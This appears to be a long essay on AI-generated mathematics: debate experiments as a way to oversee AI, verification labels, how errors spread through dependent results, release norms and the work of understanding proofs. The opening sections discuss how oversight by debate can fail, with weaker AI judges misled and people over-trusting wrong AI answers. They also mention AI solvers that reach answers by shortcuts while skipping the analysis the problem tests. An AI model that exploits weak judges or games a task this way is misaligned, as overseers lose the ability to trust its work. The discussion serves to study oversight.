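Much of the 16-point gain for single judges could have come from doubt alone, because about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. If the debate had only made them doubt everything and guess, they would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. The percentages imply that there were 92 of these judges, so their true success rate after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%.

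Voting worked better, though Carro and colleagues calculated the votes afterwards from the answers of people in the other groups. Discussion after the debate didn't help. Confidence was a useful signal, since 75% of people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%. So we can't assume that debate will help an AI judge just because it helps people.

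*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The simple oversight procedures they tested gave no overall advantage, and they recommend comparing any such procedure with accepting whatever the AI says. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who agrees with everything will also be right 90% of the time without having supervised anything. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the AI argues for both answers,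 so the judge can't just agree with it.

The size and kind of the knowledge gap also matter. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see. When judges could see everything, debate often did no better than letting them answer directly. Someone who reads an AI's proof is in the second situation, because they can see every line but don't know whether line 40 follows from line 39. None of these experiments had people judge a research-level proof or a new scientific theory.

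### Theories that have to be judged as wholes

Debate works best on claims that divide into smaller ones. But an argument can fail even if every step is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), which examines how AI models solve science problems, describes a problem that tests whether a solver can analyse an equation. A model can skip the analysis and still find the answer without a wrong step by using bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains the answer. Of the solutions flagged by a checker that looked for faulty steps, only about 42% used this kind of shortcut.

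Barnes and Christiano propose a partial remedy for misleading arguments made of true claims. In each round, the judge also decides which answer is better given everything both sides have said. An honest debater can then challenge the overall impression an argument gives. But the judge now has to assess the whole argument, which debate was supposed to avoid.

This is a bigger problem for a new conceptual scheme, which changes how people divide up a subject. For example, if biologists classify animals strictly by common descent, they must group lungfish more closely with cows than with salmon. Two models could debate the evidence for that family tree bone by bone and gene by gene. But whether biologists should therefore stop treating fish as a group depends on what they want a classification for and how well the new one works in studies nobody has done yet.

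A judge may also lack the concepts needed to understand the theory. If a concept has fixed rules for its use, as functors do, the judge can check that the debaters follow them. But Irving and colleagues point out that much human reasoning uses complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalise. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. They may trust a concept because they have seen it work for years.

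Philosophical theories are often easier to refute in a debate than to support. According to one theory, knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone looks at a clock that shows three, and it is three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. This person has a true belief and a good reason for it, yet most people would say that the person doesn't know the time. A judge needs no training to understand this objection. But a defender can accept the odd result that the person does know the time, and argue that rival theories have odder results. The dispute then stops narrowing, and the judge has to weigh the odd results of each theory against those of its rivals.

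It is also hard to measure whether debate helps with such theories. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions with no answer key, so it couldn't calculate the judges' accuracy. Researchers could instead compare the verdicts of judges who have watched an hour of debate about a new theory with those of people who have spent months working with it. If the two groups agreed, we would know that an hour of debate can replace months of study, although the theory might still be wrong.

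## From checked results to shared and understood knowledge

In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can stop being smooth. Mathematicians soon believed the theorem, because Lean had accepted a formal version of it, but they learned very little from the paper. To build on a correct result, other researchers also need:

- a label that tells them which checks it has passed
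- a record of the earlier results it relies on
- references to the people whose ideas it uses
- a way to correct it, along with everything that relies on it, when someone finds an error
- an explanation they can follow

Computers can track labels and dependencies, but explaining a result still takes experts a great deal of time. Mathematicians disagree about how much a result is worth before someone has explained it.

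### Labels for different kinds of checking

VibeMathed, the online catalogue that scores how much mathematicians cared about a problem before its solution, also gives each solution a label for how well someone has checked it:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Lean-verified | Lean accepted the proof, and someone independent confirmed that the formal statement matches the problem |
| Independently expert-verified | Named experts with no stake in the result checked and endorsed it |
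| Site-confirmed | The main public list of such problems accepted the solution, or the catalogue reproduced the check itself |
| Lean-checked, statement unaudited | Lean accepted the proof, but nobody independent has compared the formal statement with the problem |
| Unreviewed | Nobody independent has checked the mathematics |
| Contested | Someone disputes the result, or its authors have withdrawn it |

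The catalogue orders its labels from strongest to weakest but doesn't rank the top two against each other. Lean can catch a faulty step that several referees would miss, while an expert can notice that a proof answers a related but different question, or that somebody published the result decades ago.

"Lean-checked, statement unaudited" used to be part of "Lean-verified". The editors separated them because the same AI often writes both the proof and the formal statement, and it may have misread the problem.

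OpenAI's existence proof for Yang–Mills theory would probably qualify as Lean-verified, since five physicists compared its formal statement with the official problem. Most of the October release would rank much lower. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, put the number of papers with Lean proofs at 162 out of 722. Those would start as "Lean-checked, statement unaudited", and the other 560 as "Unreviewed". (OpenAI's figure of 42% fits this count if it refers to the 372 families of results. In that case about 560 manuscripts lack a Lean proof, and not 420.)

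The catalogue treats peer review as a stage of publication, not a rung on the ladder, so it records separately whether a result is an announcement, a preprint or a refereed paper. Combining the two scales would hide the fact that a Lean-verified result may exist only as a company's blog post, and that a refereed paper may have been read by one person for nine hours.

Labels also have to change as people learn more. Signed-in readers can edit a label if they explain the evidence in a note, and each edit appears in a public log. Corrections are quick, but a label is only as reliable as the reader who last edited it.

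### How one error spreads

Suppose a field has accepted five results, and someone then finds a mistake in the proof of A.

| Result | What its proof uses | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | No other result | Repair or withdraw it |
| B | A | Reopen it |
| C | No other result | Leave it alone |
| D | B and C | Reopen it |
| E | D in one proof, C alone in another | Keep it, but drop the first proof |

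D's proof never mentions A, so a reader who looked up only the results that D cites would miss the problem. E is still established because it has a proof that doesn't rely on A, even indirectly.

A reopened result may still be true. Suppose A gives a bound for every whole number n, but its proof fails at n = 2. If someone proves the bound for n ≥ 3, and B uses it only for n ≥ 10, then the error doesn't affect B. It doesn't affect D either if D uses only the statement of B. It therefore makes sense to work outward from the error, because rereading D before settling B may waste time.

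Ansätze, the research platform described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, automates part of this. In one example, a theorem passes its own check but uses a faulty lemma. The platform marks the theorem as correct only if its premises are, and passes the lemma's error on to the theorem and its corollary. It passes errors only along dependencies it can find in the manuscript's structure. When an AI has guessed that one result uses another, the platform displays the link but doesn't pass errors along it. This avoids flagging sound results by mistake, but misses some real dependencies.

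Dependencies matter more as the number of results grows. If every proof has an independent 5% chance of a fatal error, a result and the three it depends on have an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of all being sound. For a chain of 20 results, this falls to 36%. Human mathematics has probably been more reliable than this calculation suggests, because people who use a lemma often test it on their own examples and notice when it gives absurd answers. If AI systems cite each other's papers and nobody reads them, that extra testing disappears.

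DeMillo and Lipton worry most about formal libraries, where thousands of proofs may rely on one lemma. They call the danger a "Single Point of Collapse", since one false statement in a library's foundations would let Lean prove anything. To show that checkers can fail, they cite a bogus AI disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted in 2026 because of a bug. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.) An independent checker, Nanoda, also missed the error.

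The danger is real, but a formal library is also far easier to recheck than journal papers. Once programmers have fixed the bug, a computer can replay every proof and list the ones that no longer pass, which nobody can do for a century of journals. Replaying the proofs won't expose a definition that means the wrong thing, though, so people still have to review the definitions that many results share.

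A different kind of correction is necessary when an assumption turns out to be false. In late October OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Roughly, the hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a certain logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* says hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis. A typical paper proved that *if* the hypothesis is true, some other problem has no fast algorithm. Those theorems are still valid, but they are no longer a reason to believe that no fast algorithm exists, so researchers have to reopen that question for each problem.

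### What to publish with an AI-written proof

A week before the October release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) published advice on how to handle such a release responsibly. Its nine members are mathematicians and physicists, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI approached some of the members about setting up an advisory board, and they decided to create an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

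AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It starts by asking AI labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For labs that continue, the advice depends on whether anyone understands the proof. A mathematician who fully understands it should follow the usual route of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands it, the lab should:

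- search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently
- have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper
- deposit it in a repository that no AI lab controls, with a permanent identifier and a record of changes
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost
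- formalise the proof if possible, and otherwise say how much of it Lean has checked
- explain how it chose the problem, and how many comparable problems the model failed to solve

AGMAI also wants labs to pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money.

Publishing prompts and reasoning would also help with disputes over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were close to their own Navier–Stokes result when OpenAI announced its proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew far more about the pair's approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Outsiders could examine a full record of OpenAI's search for the proof, though it might not settle the dispute.

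The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), an earlier set of recommendations, came out in June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their papers and for citing earlier work. They should disclose the tools they used and say when they can't trace where an idea came from. Results must also continue to appear in peer-reviewed publications, and the declaration suggests requiring a human description of the central arguments.

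These rules suit a mathematician who uses AI to write a paper. They are hard to apply to hundreds of proofs that nobody understands, because nobody can honestly take responsibility for the proofs and journals don't have enough referees to read them all. *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite. Journals wouldn't consider papers whose main contributions came from generative AI, and arXiv would have a separate section for AI proofs, which would require a Lean proof for each entry and let people add commentary. This section would be much easier to run at this scale, but Goldberg concedes that a ban in journals would encourage some authors to lie about using AI.

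OpenAI consulted AGMAI before the October release and followed part of its advice by disclosing how many problems it had posed and supplying some Lean proofs. Infobae reports that Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found the papers' citations better than before, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the papers were AI slop. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and accepts that some results without Lean proofs may be flawed.

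Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. The company says there are thousands. It didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked whether the model had invented some of the problems it solved.

A list of failed attempts would let people estimate success rates in each field, and might save them from repeating those attempts. It could also help supervisors find problems for PhD students. Goldberg writes that finding a suitable one has become very difficult, and probably impossible, because next month's model may solve it in minutes. Problems that a leading model failed to solve would be sensible candidates, even if the next model solves some of them.

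OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes for understanding large AI results, and according to Kopalnia Wiedzy it has given $5 million to the Simons Foundation for this purpose. Constantin Kogler and a colleague needed about 160 hours to understand and rewrite one proof. If each of the 722 manuscripts in the October release took that long, $5 million would pay about $43 an hour, which might cover only one careful reading of the release. NPR estimates that the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof alone would have cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's prices.

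OpenAI asked outside experts to decide how to proceed with its late-October results. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, for instance, went to a group that includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams, who had already refuted some versions of it. The experts sign no confidentiality agreements and OpenAI claims no academic credit, but it doesn't pay them for the work.

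The Association for Human Mathematics, whose 752 members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejects this kind of cooperation. The Indian Express quotes its statement that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and that releasing over 700 files at once demonstrates power, not scholarship. The association points out that OpenAI ignored AGMAI's opening request, and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. A boycott might give mathematicians some influence over future releases, but the existing manuscripts would stay public, and with fewer experts looking at them, errors and missing credits would take longer to find.

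Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes Max Weinreich's proposal that departments value "AI-free" papers more highly in promotions, and notes that it is unclear whether such papers could cite results that used AI. In the five-result example, if an AI had written only A, B and D would also depend on AI work. Enforcing a ban on such citations would require the same record of dependencies that people use to trace errors.

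### Technical debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for code that works but was written quickly and left in a mess, so that everyone who later has to change it loses time. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) applies the term to proofs and says that AI models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. They often produce "math slop", which may be correct and even contain important new ideas but is needlessly complicated and very unpleasant to read.

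Everyone who reads a messy proof has to repeat the work of understanding it. Suppose ten researchers need a proof, and each spends 160 hours working through the AI's version, for a total of 1,600 hours. If only one of them worked through that version and then spent another 80 hours writing a clear account, and the other nine could learn the proof from it in 20 hours each, the total would be 420 hours.

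Whoever writes the account gives up 80 hours, while the other nine get the benefit. Cohn notes that mathematicians receive less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one, even if they understand it better. In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao calls this an incentive gap and gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Suppose an AI formalised it in a million lines of tangled code. Mathematicians would learn that the classification is true, which is better than nothing. But far fewer people would volunteer to write a clean version that others could learn from and reuse, because they would no longer be the first to formalise it.

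Human solvers usually help to clear this debt. Cohn describes lists of open problems as invitations: people who solve one benefit from the community's guidance, and in return they help others absorb the solution and pose new problems. Maryna Viazovska solved the problem of how to pack spheres most densely in eight dimensions, which Cohn had worked on for years. Her solution opened up new work that Cohn could join, and within about a week the two of them and three colleagues had extended her method to 24 dimensions.

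Even a brilliant mathematician can fail to make a result understood. Shinichi Mochizuki published a claimed proof of the ABC conjecture in 2012, and most number theorists still can't follow it or don't accept it. Cohn points out that even if the proof is valid, it hasn't had the effect one would hope for, because Mochizuki has been unable to explain it to the rest of the field.

### Generation, verification and digestion

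Tao divides the work on a problem into three stages. Someone has to find a proof (generation), check it for errors (verification), and then work out its main ideas, how it connects to earlier work and which questions it helps to answer (digestion). People used to do all three, and anyone who had spent months finding a proof had usually digested much of it along the way. AI has made generation and verification far faster, but Tao says that digestion "has not budged", and he calls the result proof indigestion.

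He saw this on the website that lists Erdős's problems. At the time of the talk, about 20 AI-assisted solutions were waiting there with notes from people who said they had no time to check or explain them. One correct ten-page AI-generated proof included a long proof of a lemma without identifying it as Mertens's theorem, a standard result about prime numbers. A human author would have cited the theorem. Readers of the AI's version could easily have mistaken this routine step for the main idea.

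The Navier–Stokes proof had the same fault on a larger scale. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting, but that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". James Maynard of Oxford also found it very hard to learn anything from it. Buckmaster called it terribly written, and admitted that his own AI-assisted results weren't very well written either, because he had rushed to publish them. The Lean version won't always help a reader who gets stuck, because it differs from the paper in places.

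Even a short result that is easy to check can add little understanding. The Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain maps built from polynomials can always be reversed, remained unresolved from 1884 until July 2026, when an AI found a counterexample only a few lines long. Goldberg writes that anyone can check it but that it "doesn't really teach us anything". The counterexample doesn't explain why so many people failed to find it, or which similar maps can be reversed.

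Digestion can also make a result more reliable. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that one wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation. If readers know a proof's strategy and can see how it handles each main difficulty, they have good reason to expect that they can repair a local mistake. If a proof is just a long series of steps, they can't tell whether an error is a typo or invalidates the whole argument.

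Tao judges whether people have digested a proof by asking whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions. DeMillo and Lipton suggest making AI companies pass a similar test. The American Mathematical Society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts for short talks at its meetings, so a company could choose one result and send somebody to explain it, defend the definitions and answer questions. Acceptance wouldn't certify the proof, but a company that presented nonsense would damage its reputation. The company would also have to digest at least that one result itself.

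AI systems may soon be able to explain their proofs well. Klowden and Tao treat the ability to explain and defend a proof as a sign of understanding that still separates people from machines, and ask whether we would have to change our standard for understanding if AI acquired it. An AI that answered questions would make it easier for people to learn a proof. But if the aim is human understanding, a person would still have to be able to explain and defend the proof without the AI.

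### Proofs that nobody can survey

Well before language models existed, people were arguing about proofs too long to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this had changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a person can look over the whole argument and check it. Nobody had checked the four-colour proof this way, so belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly, as in an experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but it isn't part of what makes something a proof.

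Proof assistants have strengthened Teller's case. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. Referees worked on the proof for years but couldn't certify all of it. Hales then led a project to formalise it, which finished in 2014. No one can survey the formal proof either, but experts can read the small kernel that checked it. Most people would sensibly trust a well-tested kernel over an exhausted referee, though the Collatz bug showed that this still requires some trust in machines.

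In the same year as Tymoczko, DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which other people read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it elsewhere. This process catches errors and also improves definitions. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued about such cases for a century before settling which solids the theorem covers. A proof assistant with a suitable definition would have accepted the theorem straight away, without anyone having to consider these cases.

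They are right that an unread proof does not go through this process. But proofs have always existed partly to give people grounds for believing a theorem, and mathematicians who have barely understood the Navier–Stokes paper still have excellent grounds for believing its theorem. This makes it hard to accept DeMillo and Lipton's stronger recent claim that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all".

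A better argument is that mathematicians have always wanted understanding more than theorems. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in a 1994 essay that mathematicians produce human understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, likewise calls understanding the product of the work and theorems its residue. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls a theorem that was easy to state and prove once the right definitions were in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts to express it.

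Thurston's essay also describes how he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years people were leaving the subject. Some had heard that he was leaving few problems to solve, and his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into helping others think as he did, and that field grew. The October release resembles the foliations episode, but it covers seventeen branches of mathematics, and the solver isn't at seminars to explain its work.

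The 25 Fields medallists who signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026) see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). They warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas, and that AI's ideas won't become part of mathematics unless willing mathematicians develop them.

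Others think the medallists are too attached to how mathematics works now. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups already takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. That precedent only partly supports his view, because human authors understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, whereas an AI may produce a proof that no one has ever understood any part of.

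András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. He also argues that mathematicians shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Goldberg shares the medallists' aim but sees "no advantage in holding back truth" and would have companies simply post their statements with Lean proofs.

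An answer can be valuable without an explanation, because people sometimes use only the statement of a theorem. If researchers learned that the exponential time hypothesis is false, they would know to start looking for algorithms they had thought impossible, even before anyone understood the refutation. Someone who runs a program may need a guarantee that it never gives a wrong answer, but not care why.

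For many famous problems, though, people wanted the method more than the answer. Engineers were already using the Navier–Stokes equations every day. Buckmaster hoped a solution would provide a "new toolkit" for understanding complicated flows, which might lead to better models of turbulence. A Lean proof that nobody has understood supplies the answer without the toolkit. That is a good reason to fund the work of understanding the proof, but it doesn't justify keeping the answer secret.

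### Whether anyone has to read them

If a proof takes weeks to understand, mathematicians may reasonably decide not to study most proofs. Karagila's colleagues were debating this option in November. DeMillo and Lipton say that nobody is obliged to read a file because it is on GitHub, and that whoever produces a result has to show why it matters.

Moving on works well for results that nobody needed, but it is riskier for important problems. Few students will spend years on a question that a company has already marked as solved, even if no human understands the solution. Tao has warned that undigested solutions contaminate mathematics by discouraging people from looking for more enlightening ones.

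Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more cheerful. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he imagines a library, written by superintelligent AIs, that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians there could never prove anything new, but Litt thinks they would be "unbelievably excited" and start reading at once, because their job is already to understand things.

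The thought experiment is persuasive about why people do mathematics, but it leaves out how they make a living. Universities judge young mathematicians largely by the open problems they have solved, and Litt's library leaves none to solve. Readers would also need a way to choose what to read. Litt says that in the first round of First Proof, AI models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their correct solutions.

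Mathematicians sometimes reward people for explaining what is already known to be true. DeMillo and Lipton mention the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Two mathematicians proved it in 1896 using complex analysis. In the late 1940s, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that avoided complex analysis, and in 1950 Selberg won a Fields Medal, partly for that work. If universities gave similar credit to the first person to explain an AI's proof, students would have a reason to work on problems that a machine had already solved.
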